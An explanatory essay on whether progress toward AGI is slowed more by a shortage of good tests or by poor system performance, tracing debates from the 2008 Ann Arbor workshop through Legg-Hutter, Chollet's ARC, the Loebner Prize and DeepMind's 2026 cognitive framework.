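# Is AGI research held back by a lack of good tests or by poor performance on existing ones?

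## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, including the ability to learn new tasks. Researchers who want to build one have argued since at least 2008 about what slows them down. Much of the argument is about whether the field lacks tests that would show progress toward general intelligence, or already has such tests and builds systems that do badly on them.

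The term "AGI" predates the debate over tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AGI developer Ben Goertzel. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one kind of task. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the chess computer Deep Blue as the classic example of narrow AI. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but its makers could not have applied it to another problem without substantial reprogramming.

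### A benchmark in miniature

A test, in the broad sense, is any procedure that turns a system's behaviour into a judgement or a score, such as an hour's conversation with a sceptical judge. A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare systems.

Suppose someone invents 500 board games that nobody has played and turns them into a benchmark called New Rules. For each game, a system gets a page of rules and a position partway through play, and must find a winning move. The organisers publish 400 of the games with their answers and keep the other 100 secret. A system scores one point for each secret game in which it finds a winning move.

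During training, developers adjust the system and may use the 400 published games however they like. During evaluation, the organisers score the finished system on the 100 secret games, called held-out items. They keep these games secret because a system with the answers in its training data could repeat them without working anything out from the rules.

A score of 35 means little by itself, so the organisers also give the secret games to sixty adults, whose average score of 70 is the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues want baselines from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the system. They would then report the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms.

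Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give conditions under which a score on held-out items is a fair estimate of how a system would do on new items of the same kind. The items must be independent of the system, they must be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them. New Rules may have too few games. If a system would solve a third of all such games, its score on any hundred of them has a standard error of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100), or about 4.7 percentage points. The difference between a score of 37 on one set of a hundred games and 31 on another may therefore reflect only which games were in each set.

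A bottleneck is the input to research whose improvement would speed progress most for the same effort. For example, a team whose system scores 35 on New Rules might have money for one more year, which they could spend on writing better games or on trying new ways to train the system. Their bottleneck is tests if better games would get them sooner to a machine that picks up unfamiliar tasks as people do, and training methods if new methods would get them there sooner.

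### Gauging distance and choosing changes

People want to use a test like this both to measure how far the field has come and to decide which changes to a system to keep.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) attempts to measure how close AI systems are to AGI, which it defines as matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. It adapts tests that psychologists give to people, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Such scores depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A system that scores 70 on New Rules matches the average adult at learning board games from a page of rules. To conclude that it is equally good at learning new tasks in general, one has to assume that board games are representative of other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this kind of reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M on a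 set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. Inferences about general intelligence depend almost entirely on the assumptions.

Choosing between changes is a more modest task that comes up every week. Suppose the New Rules team adds a memory component and the score rises from 31 to 35. To decide whether to keep it, they need to know whether the higher-scoring version really is better and whether it will still be better when built at full size. They can decide this without knowing what a score of 35 means in human terms.

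Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this use of tests in *Signal and Noise*. Trying every option on a large language model is too expensive, so developers compare options on small models and use the winner in the large one. The researchers trained small models on 25 different bodies of text and checked whether the better model in each pair was still better at one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They called the share of pairs that kept their order the benchmark's "decision accuracy". They also measured each benchmark's signal, which is how widely it spreads the models' scores, and its noise, which is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone. A benchmark could therefore measure the right ability and still be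 useless for choosing changes, because the models' scores are too close together or fluctuate too much.

A benchmark can also be useful for comparing models even when its scores are a poor measure of their performance elsewhere. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of image-recognition models on one dataset largely carries over to others, but their scores do not. For general systems, the essay warns that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

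The dispute over AGI is mainly about how to choose which changes to make to AI systems. An accurate measure of the distance to AGI would settle bets and might bring in some funding, but it would speed up research only if someone could use it to choose the next step. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues sort the claims that builders make about their systems into four types. They think the most common is probably that a modification has improved a system. For example, version 8 of Soar, a long-running design for a general problem-solver, proved more robust than version 7 and better at learning. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer hoped for a benchmark that would set research priorities. Each team would work on whatever part of its system would raise the score most, without having to debate whether object recognition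 or logic should come first.

### Three complaints that sound alike

"We have no good tests" can mean that nobody has written a test for some ability, in which case the remedy is to write one. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps of this kind in tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

It can also mean that the tests measure the wrong thing. Somebody might do well on New Rules with a program that translates the rules into code and then searches through millions of moves. This is gaming the test, which means scoring well without using the ability the test is meant to show. Adding more board games of the same sort would not fix this.

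It can also mean that the tests are too hard or too easy to show differences between systems. If every system scores between 0 and 2 on New Rules, the benchmark is at its floor, and the scores can't be used to separate promising designs from hopeless ones. The same problem arises if the best systems all score 99, when the benchmark is saturated. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to identify, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Rohrer's list of what an AGI benchmark needs therefore includes "range", which means giving meaningful results both for rudimentary systems and for ones that exceed people.

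The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation, has drawn both of the last two complaints. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account of a 2009 workshop, records the complaints that the test is too hard and that it measures the wrong thing, since the machine has to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence. An easier Turing test would let systems score above the minimum, but it would still reward fooling people, perhaps even more than the current test does.

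Surveys tend not to distinguish between these complaints. The professional society AAAI (2025) asked AI researchers whether a lack of rigour in evaluation was impeding research progress; 75% agreed and 8% disagreed. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) gives the number of respondents as 475. "Lack of rigour" could cover any of the complaints, or simple carelessness. The question was also about AI research as a whole, and respondents could agree that a lack of rigour impedes progress without thinking it the main obstacle.

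### From Ann Arbor to the mailing list

The dispute took shape at a series of small meetings. John Laird of the University of Michigan and Pat Langley of Arizona State University organised two workshops on evaluating human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in October 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. The US Office of Naval Research funded the first, and Goertzel took part.

Laird and colleagues wrote up the Ann Arbor group's discussion, which set out to describe the problem and deliberately did not propose tests. They complained that the field had no shared evaluation procedures or testbeds, which made it hard to tell when anyone had made progress, and they explained why this was hard to fix. No single task defines human-level intelligence. The parts of such a system interact, so it is difficult to credit a piece of behaviour to any one of them. Good behaviour may also owe more to knowledge that programmers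 put in by hand than to the design under study. An Air Force programme had compared four designs on a few tasks in one domain, and one of its lessons was how hard it is to control for that built-in knowledge. In New Rules, for example, two designs might both score 35 even though one got half its points from its programmer's knowledge of board games.

In October 2009 Goertzel and Itamar Arel held the AGI Roadmap Workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. According to the Foresight Institute's account from the following week, participants looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. The account's writer proposed sending a robot into a stranger's home to make coffee. In the published roadmap, Adams and colleagues wrote that, apart from the many technical and theoretical challenges, the greatest impediment to progress was the lack of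 a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

The disagreement became public in June 2011. On the 15th, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested in the post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that the difficulty might come from general intelligence itself, which may do little until most of its parts are in place. An argument followed on an AGI mailing list, and Goertzel copied extracts into the comments under the post.

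Russell Wallace answered the title's question with "Because of the G". He argued that a general system has to do many things, so a high score on one test reveals little, and only a compound of many different tasks would be even somewhat reliable. Tim Tyler replied that one should then use lots of tests and have a machine generate them, and he pointed to a talk in which Legg reported doing so. Goertzel objected that somebody must still decide how much each test counts, and that different weightings would put different systems first. Suppose system A scores 60 on New Rules and 20 on a reading test, while system B scores 30 and 45. A wins by 40 to 37.5 if the tests count equally, but B wins by 40 to about 33 if reading counts double.

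Tyler still thought people had figured out how to test intelligence, and he counted this among the "solved problems." Goertzel answered, "Absolutely not." He thought people had learned to test certain forms of human intelligence, and that the scores are meaningful because they correlate with other useful abilities in humans. He gave the example of verbal analogies. People who do well at them tend to be capable in many other ways, but the narrow programs that solved them reasonably well had no other useful capabilities.

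Tyler and Goertzel were partly addressing different questions. Tyler had in mind a recipe for producing tests, while Goertzel was asking whether the resulting scores would mean the same thing in a machine as in a person, which is a question of construct validity. Goertzel's point about weights bears most directly on daily research, because the weights that determine which system wins also determine which changes a team keeps. Legg, whose work Tyler had cited, later co-authored the paper by Burnell and colleagues, who judge existing benchmarks insufficient for reliably evaluating AI's cognitive capabilities. This suggests that "solved" was premature, though it does not show Tyler was wrong, because a sound recipe can exist for years before anyone carries it out in full.

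### Where the money goes

Three positions have come out of these exchanges. The first, the test-shortage view, is that the main obstacle to AGI is the lack of tests that track general intelligence. The second, the performance view, is that adequate tests exist and the main obstacle is that systems do badly on them. Goertzel and Wigmore's post raised the third as a possibility, that nobody can usefully test partial progress toward AGI.

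The two views lead to different funding decisions. A funder who thinks good tests are lacking should pay people to write tasks, recruit human volunteers for baselines and keep the held-out items secret. If poor performance is the problem, the same people and money should go into new designs and training methods, and another benchmark would be a distraction. In the AAAI survey, 30% of respondents already spent more than 30% of their working time on evaluation.

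Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers should not worry all that much about producing compelling intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI system, like two-thirds of a brain, may not be much use. A funder who accepts this has to choose a design based on its theory, because a project two-thirds of the way to AGI could get the same scores as one that will never work. Even so, Goertzel and Wigmore wrote that they would love a rigorous way to test intermediate progress, in part to have something convincing to show to sceptics and funding sources.

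## The view that good tests are missing

People who hold this view argue that researchers improve what they can measure, and that nobody can yet measure general ability. Researchers therefore work on narrow tasks, where they can show results, and neglect general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, suggested that AI may have succeeded only at narrow tasks because those were the only ones where researchers could define their goal precisely enough to measure progress. If that is right, a good test of general ability would change what researchers work on and would be more valuable than another system design.

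### Does measuring something improve it?

Developers of language models base every training decision on benchmark scores, from the mix of data to which version to release, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on refining such models with human feedback. Fast scoring also seems to help. According to the computer scientist Paul Cohen, machine-translation researchers became much more productive once software could score their output, sometimes daily, in place of slow and subjective human judges. People also cite the precedent of speech recognition, where shared tests arrived in the 1980s.

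A test can also attract people who were working on other things. ARC Prize runs a million-dollar contest on a set of puzzles that Chollet designed, and it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to work on the puzzles (ARC Prize, 2024). It is hard to tell how many would have done so without the prize money.

However, the RLHF Book lecture also describes benchmarks as mirroring the training goals of their era. If developers decide to build chatbots and somebody then writes a chatbot benchmark, the benchmark may speed up the work, but it did not set the direction. The test-shortage view holds only if tests also set the direction.

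The Turing test counts somewhat against the view that good tests are missing, because it is the most famous test of general ability and hardly anyone has seriously tried to pass it. Laird and colleagues noted in 2009 that no major project on human-level AI used it for evaluation. The main competitors for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, did not appear to be pursuing human-level AI.

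Cohen had offered an explanation in a talk to the US national AI conference in 2004. He was confident that the right challenges would bring good progress, but he thought the Turing test was the wrong sort because it was so far out of reach that few researchers attempted it. When he asked one Loebner entrant how many hands he had, the program replied that it didn't really care. He also thought that researchers who failed the test learned nothing about what to fix, and he compared this to getting a form rejection letter after a job interview.

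Cohen wanted tests that are only slightly out of reach, get harder in steps and give entrants specific feedback on what worked. His best example was RoboCup, the robot football competition. Its organisers aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years, but they held the first tabletop games on a ping-pong table. A committee makes the rules a little harder each year.

Psychologists have a formula that shows why the difficulty of a test matters so much. It comes from item response theory, a method for designing exams, and Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, recommends it for testing machines. The probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

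p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. One of his examples has a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. Systems with abilities of 0 and 1 would get this question right about 11% and 14% of the time, while systems with abilities of 2.5 and 3.5 would get it right about 39% and 71% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in both pairs, but a hundred such questions would reliably separate only the stronger pair. Researchers can therefore improve what they measure if the test is pitched near the level of their systems. A test far above that level leaves them all at the floor, however well it captures intelligence.

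RoboCup is set at the right level, but Adams and colleagues thought its modified football too narrow for an AGI benchmark. To avoid narrowness, Cohen required a system to attempt everything in some wide field and accepted poor work at first. He considered a program that could play any two-person strategy game, even badly, a good start, but dismissed one that plays chess brilliantly as "history". One of his proposed challenges, Handy Andy, was to produce a five-page report on any subject.

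Software can now do much of what Handy Andy required. The OpenAI researcher Shunyu Yao had the company's Deep Research tool read his lecture slides and write the first draft of his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Language models developed roughly as Cohen recommended, attempting almost any subject before they handled many of them well. But it is not obvious that a test led developers to build them that way.

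### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes between two ways of testing, and whether anyone measures general ability depends on this distinction. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a job its designers had in mind, such as translating technical documents. Ability-oriented evaluation is meant to show which tasks a system could do, or learn to do, without having been prepared for them.

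When he writes in his survey that "a lack of evaluation is no longer the problem", he means that researchers now usually test their systems, not that their tests are adequate. The remark follows a count of papers at a conference on AI and law, where the share reporting no evaluation fell from more than 60% in 1987 to 20% by 2011. He objects to what researchers measure. None of the contests and benchmarks he surveyed seemed able to show whether the AI systems of his day were more intelligent than those of decades before.

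A formula in the survey helps to show why. A system's overall score is usually an average over a set of problems M:

Φ = Σ p(μ) · R(μ)

Here R(μ) is the system's expected result on problem μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that problem. Someone who wants a translation program can choose problems and weights that match their own documents. There is no agreed set of problems or weights for general ability, so the formula leaves the main question open. Laird and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they wanted to say how general a system was, because the field had no measure of how diverse a set of tasks is.

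Human intelligence tests, which psychologists have refined for a century, may not work as tests of AI. Hernández-Orallo describes a program of less than 1,000 lines, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that averaged about 96 across twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. It recognised the kind of question and ran a routine that they had written for that kind. Sanghi and Dowe were clear that the program was not intelligent. A person who does well on an unfamiliar IQ test works out the answers during the test, but Sanghi and Dowe had seen the kinds of question beforehand and done most of the reasoning themselves.

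### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argued more generally that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data. Neither necessarily makes the system better at new tasks. His example is a lookup table that matches each situation to the most similar one in its memory and repeats the stored response. With enough examples, such a table could "solve" any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would be useless at a new game.

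His example from real research is OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gets out of its priors and experience over some range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has already met. Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge both score 35 on New Rules, but one practised on all 400 published games and the other on only 40. By Chollet's definition, the system that practised on 40 games is more intelligent.

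His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the intelligent system writes a program for the task, gets feedback on how that program responded to a situation, updates itself and writes another. During evaluation, only the last program runs, and its average score measures skill. Intelligence is a property of the process that wrote the program. Engineers did most of that work for Deep Blue, so its victory over Kasparov was evidence of their intelligence.

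A test of intelligence in this sense has to control for both priors and training data. Its tasks must be new to both the system and its developers, and the test's makers must state what knowledge they assume. Chollet would assume only a basic grasp of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, which one theory in developmental psychology says people are born with. He designed the puzzle benchmark ARC this way, and the best score in its 2024 contest was 55.5%.

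Accounting for a system's prior knowledge and experience is difficult, though. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate. A language model's experience may include much of the public internet, and someone would have to decide how much of that counts as practice for a given puzzle. Laird and colleagues had suggested an easier measurement, based on how much additional knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs before it can do a new task. This ignores what went into the system originally, so a developer who had paid for extensive general training would still have an advantage. But a chess program that had to be rebuilt to play draughts would score poorly.

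Not everyone needs to measure efficiency, either. A law firm that needs contracts may not care how much text a system read before it could write them. Chollet accepts that task scores are the right measure when the task itself is the goal. He thinks they mislead only people who are trying to build something general.

### Why researchers chose narrow tasks

Even if nobody was measuring general ability, researchers may have neglected it for other reasons. Chollet only hypothesises that the lack of measures, together with muddled ideas about intelligence, led to the neglect. Cohen blamed social and academic pressure to specialise, and noted that many researchers find specialised work easier and more productive. Hernández-Orallo suggests that general tests were missing partly because there were few general systems to test, so task-oriented evaluation seemed good enough.

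Yao's history of the field also counts against the view that missing tests have held research back much. He says that researchers spent decades mainly developing new training methods and models, and that this worked. By 2025, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had begun to generalise, and a single recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, using a computer with mouse and keyboard, and answering questions at length. So systems became much more general while most benchmarks still consisted of separate tasks. This should not have happened if researchers needed a test of general ability to move beyond narrow work.

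Someone who holds the test-shortage view could reply that AI systems would have become skilled at many tasks sooner with better tests, but this is hard to check. They could also argue, as Chollet's work suggests, that skill at many tasks may not show intelligence, since developers may have produced it by training on an enormous amount of data.

Yao thinks evaluation is now more important than training. He expects the recipe to beat most new benchmarks of the usual kind, so he sees little point in writing harder versions. He would rather question the assumptions that benchmarks share. For example, a system tested on a 500-task benchmark normally does each task separately, and its score is the average. A software engineer at Google, by contrast, does tasks one after another and gets better as the code becomes familiar. An AI system that starts afresh each time cannot improve this way. Yao thinks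 it needs long-term memory, and that academics lack benchmarks to demonstrate the need.

Yao's position differs from the one Laird, Adams and their colleagues took around 2010, because he thinks tests became the bottleneck only after training methods had succeeded. He also wants new tests to focus on real-world usefulness, whereas Chollet wants them to measure intelligence.

### Two attempts to fill the gap

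Adams and colleagues called the lack of a common framework the "greatest impediment to progress", but their remark supports the test-shortage view less than it seems to. The framework they wanted is more than a test. They complained, for instance, that nearly every project to give an AI system a robotic or simulated body had used its own incompatible set-up, which other groups typically could not reproduce. A shared robot would help with this even if nobody wrote a new test for it. They had also set aside technical and theoretical challenges, so they were not claiming that the lack of a framework held the field back more than the lack of good designs did.

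Adams and colleagues thought it practically impossible to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, so they proposed a set of scenarios instead, each combining an environment with tasks. In one, a system learns to play video games its developers have never seen, using only the picture, sound and controls. In others, systems attend a preschool, work through the grade-school reading curriculum, or watch a film and retell it in words. A virtual student joins a real high-school class through a big screen. In the Wozniak test, a robot makes coffee in a stranger's home. The test is named after Steve Wozniak of Apple, who had said in an interview that he doubted a robot would ever do this. There are seven scenarios, counting the preschool for robots and the preschool for virtual agents separately.

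They offered a rough measure of progress. If a system does well, in several scenarios, on tasks that cover a quarter of the abilities on their list, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At half, the makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there.

Adams and colleagues chose not to put the abilities in order, because any order would have favoured some groups' approaches over others'. Deep learning researchers, for example, tended to start with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic tended to start with language and inference. Leaving out an order made the roadmap easier for everyone to accept, but it also meant teams could not use the roadmap to decide what to work on next.

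In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more specific framework, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

To evaluate a system, testers score it on a broad range of held-out tasks, collect a human baseline on the same tasks, and compare the two faculty by faculty, which produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses. A system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning and only 20% at learning, and its developers would then know to work on learning. Cohen found that the Turing test lacked this kind of feedback.

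The test that Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose may still not be the one Chollet wanted. They measure what a system accomplishes, deliberately ignore how it does so, and count any built-in tools as part of the system. Chollet thinks ignoring method is how the field ended up with machines that perform tasks well without being intelligent. Held-out tasks don't show how much training on similar tasks a system has had. A system with vast training might therefore lead on DeepMind's profile but do badly on a strict measure of learning efficiency. A funder persuaded that a good test is missing would still have to choose which one to pay for.

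Burnell and colleagues announced a DeepMind-funded contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest ran from 17 March to 16 April, and entrants could try their tests on several leading models. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes how one pair entered two tests, one of metacognition and one of executive functions, and won a prize for the second.

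### If proposals are plentiful, what is scarce?

It is hard to believe that a shortage of tests could hold up a field for decades when people can enter a prizewinning test in a contest that is open for a month. Cohen himself said that AI researchers lacked neither challenge problems nor the imagination to invent more. Hernández-Orallo's survey lists more than thirty contests and collections of problems, in areas from theorem proving to poker.

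Most of those measure performance at particular tasks, however, and the more ambitious proposals were mostly not implemented. Chollet names four suites of tests for machines' cognitive abilities that nobody had implemented: the Newell test, a "cognitive decathlon", the Turing Olympics and the I-Athlon. Thinking of tasks is a small part of making a test. Burnell and colleagues also want secret test items, a representative sample of people and an independent audit, and someone has to show that the scores reflect the ability in question. The view that good tests are missing is therefore more plausible if it means a shortage of finished tests rather than of ideas for them.

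Nobody may have finished these tests because funders and universities gave little credit for the work, which would fit the test-shortage view well. Another possible reason is that there was not much to test. If someone had built a suite for all ten faculties in 2009, nearly every system would probably have scored near the minimum on most of it, and the scores could not have guided anyone. By Cohen's own standard, a good test of general ability would not have been possible until systems came close to passing it. In that case, the lack of tests was partly a result of poor performance.

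Cohen's account of RoboCup suggests a way around this. Its organisers made the game easy enough for robots to play all of it badly before they could see, navigate and cooperate well, and the robots improved over the years. Cohen believed that if the organisers had started with separate tests of each skill, robot teams would probably still not be playing whole games. Football can be simplified with a smaller pitch and better lighting, but it is less clear how a test of general intelligence could have been simplified in 2009. By 2026 the problem was smaller, because DeepMind's entrants had models that could attempt almost any task in text. The case for paying for better tests is therefore stronger now than when Laird and Adams made it.

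## The view that the tests exist and systems fail them

Supporters of the performance view think researchers have had enough tests for a long time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes one that the French psychologist Alfred Binet developed in 1905, in which children named parts of the body, compared weights and counted coins. Turing proposed his conversation test in 1950. Most people can do what these tests require, and for decades no single machine could. On this view, researchers didn't need a more precise test to learn that machines were far from general intelligence.

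Gaming a test produces false passes, so it is less of a worry for an argument that rests on failures. But false failures are also possible. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that a machine taking the Turing test has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, so an intelligent machine could fail for being unlike a person.

Their survey also casts doubt on whether researchers had many usable tests. IBM had not fully specified its "toddler Turing test", and a company called Adaptive AI had not published its tests of whether a system thinks as well as a small mammal. Another proposal left researchers to devise problems for a common pool. Legg and Hutter knew of only one formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test, the C-Test, which consists of puzzles like those in IQ tests. In 2007, the view that systems were failing existing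 tests therefore had to rely mostly on tests that were far too hard for machines.

### Intelligence as a weighted sum

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence for any machine, without reference to people. In their definition, an agent repeatedly takes an action, receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. They chose rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, just as psychologists use food to show an animal what they want it to do. They acknowledge that a low score may only mean that the agent never worked out what the task was.

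They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
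- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter assume it never exceeds some fixed limit.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so if one game in New Rules needs a program ten bits longer than another, it counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible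 score.

If this definition is right, researchers have known since 2007 exactly what to maximise, and their remaining problem is to build agents that score higher. However, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments, and perhaps replacing K with a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also accounts for how long a program runs.

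Legg and Joel Veness later built a prototype that generated random programs in a very small programming language and used each one as an environment. It ran an agent in each environment for a limited number of steps and averaged the agent's rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so a plain average already gives more weight to simple environments. Tim Tyler had machine-generated tests like these in mind when he called testing intelligence a solved problem in 2011.

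### Change the language, change the winner

Goertzel replied to Tyler that different weights rank different systems first. Legg and Hutter's formula bases the weights on program length, so they still depend on the choice of programming language.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.6 in the maze and 0.3 in the card game, while agent B can expect 0.4 and 0.9. In one programming language, the shortest program for the maze is 3 bits long and the shortest for the card game is 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The agents then score

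A: 0.6/8 + 0.3/32 ≈ 0.084

B: 0.4/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.078

A second language has built-in commands for shuffling and dealing, so the card game now takes 3 bits and the maze 5. The scores become

A: 0.6/32 + 0.3/8 ≈ 0.056

B: 0.4/32 + 0.9/8 = 0.125

A wins narrowly in the first language, and B wins by more than two to one in the second, although neither agent has changed.

One reply is that the choice of language can alter program lengths by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter also allow testers to measure complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, so that environments resembling the real world receive more weight. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose the background knowledge.

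A better reply for the performance view is that an agent that does better in every environment ranks first whatever the weights are. In 2007 people were better than any one machine at nearly everything outside a few specialities such as chess and arithmetic, so a tester would have needed very odd weights to rank a machine above them. Goertzel's objection therefore barely weakens the claim that machines were failing, though it still counts against using the formula to choose between two versions of a system.

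Laird and colleagues objected that formal definitions of this kind give no practical guidance. Legg and Hutter had made much the same complaint about the Turing test, and they thought a science needs to define its central concept before it can measure practical advances. Because the environments in the sampled version are random programs, a developer who improves an agent's results on them may not have improved anything that people care about, even if the results show where the agent lost points.

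### The da Vinci prize

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, thought the field lacked basic science rather than better tests. He wrote about this after serving as a referee at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991.

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) explains that the contest's organisers knew no program could pass the full Turing test, so they made it easier. Each contestant chose a single topic, and the rules barred judges from using "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The judges ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the humans began. The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its nonsense seemed appropriate. Five judges thought it was a person. Three judges mistook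 one of the people, a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare, for a computer.

Computer experts could easily pick out the programs. Many of the programs repeated the judges' words back to them, a trick that went back to ELIZA, a 1965 program. The contest's director, Robert Epstein, concluded that the field had made little progress in twenty-five years.

Shieber disagreed. He asked readers to imagine an annual prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1492 and awarded to whoever gets highest. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so everyone else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress, since people are still making springs. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will eventually help people fly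 but doesn't help anyone win the contest.

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered vehicle to fly a half-mile figure-of-eight course. Paul MacCready's team won the Kremer Prize in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber thinks a prize like this helps when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. He thought the Loebner Prize met neither condition.

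Cohen later asked for tests only slightly out of reach, and Shieber also favoured tests at the edge of current technology. He approved of tests in which programs transcribed speech or answered questions from a database, because researchers could adjust the difficulty. But he did not think such tests would lead to general intelligence. At the Message Understanding Conferences, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams had moved towards simpler methods such as spotting keywords, because these scored well on the limited task. Shieber concluded that any test easy enough for the programs of his day would reward such tricks. He wanted Loebner to spend the money on something like a Nobel Prize, in which a committee would reward important discoveries even if they didn't change anyone's score.

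Hugh Loebner, who founded the prize, replied that he had insisted on an annual contest so that someone could spend years on the equivalent of the aerofoil, knowing there would still be a prize at the end. He added that work on springs might have been useful in its own right, for instance by giving Mozart a more comfortable ride to Vienna in 1781.

His first point would be stronger if the contest had paid anyone during those years. The money went to whoever had the best program at the time. In 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy, against only two other programs. As for Mozart, almost any research may have useful by-products, so this is a weak reason to choose a particular prize.

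Shieber's argument supports the performance view in that he blames slow progress on missing science. But it also shows that a test everyone fails can miss progress. Epstein concluded from the failures that the field had stood still, whereas Shieber thought it had made important progress that the contest could not detect. A research funder who trusted the contest might have stopped funding work comparable to da Vinci's anatomical studies.

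### A decathlon for two-year-olds

DARPA had a chance to test whether an easier and broader battery would help. It had run a very successful race for driverless vehicles and wanted an equivalent for cognition. According to Simpson and Twardy's *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, the agency held a workshop in January 2005 and commissioned a report on why earlier proposals had failed. The report recommended an ambitious but realistic test that competitors could not pass with "cheap tricks" and that would show which parts of a system needed work.

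One candidate was a "cognitive decathlon", an idea from the early 1990s. A program would compete against other all-rounders on its total score, without having to beat the specialists at any one event. Mueller's *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* set out a version in 2008 for a DARPA programme on brain-inspired designs. This version had roughly twenty tasks in six groups: vision, search and navigation, using the hands, learning facts, learning words, and simple movement.

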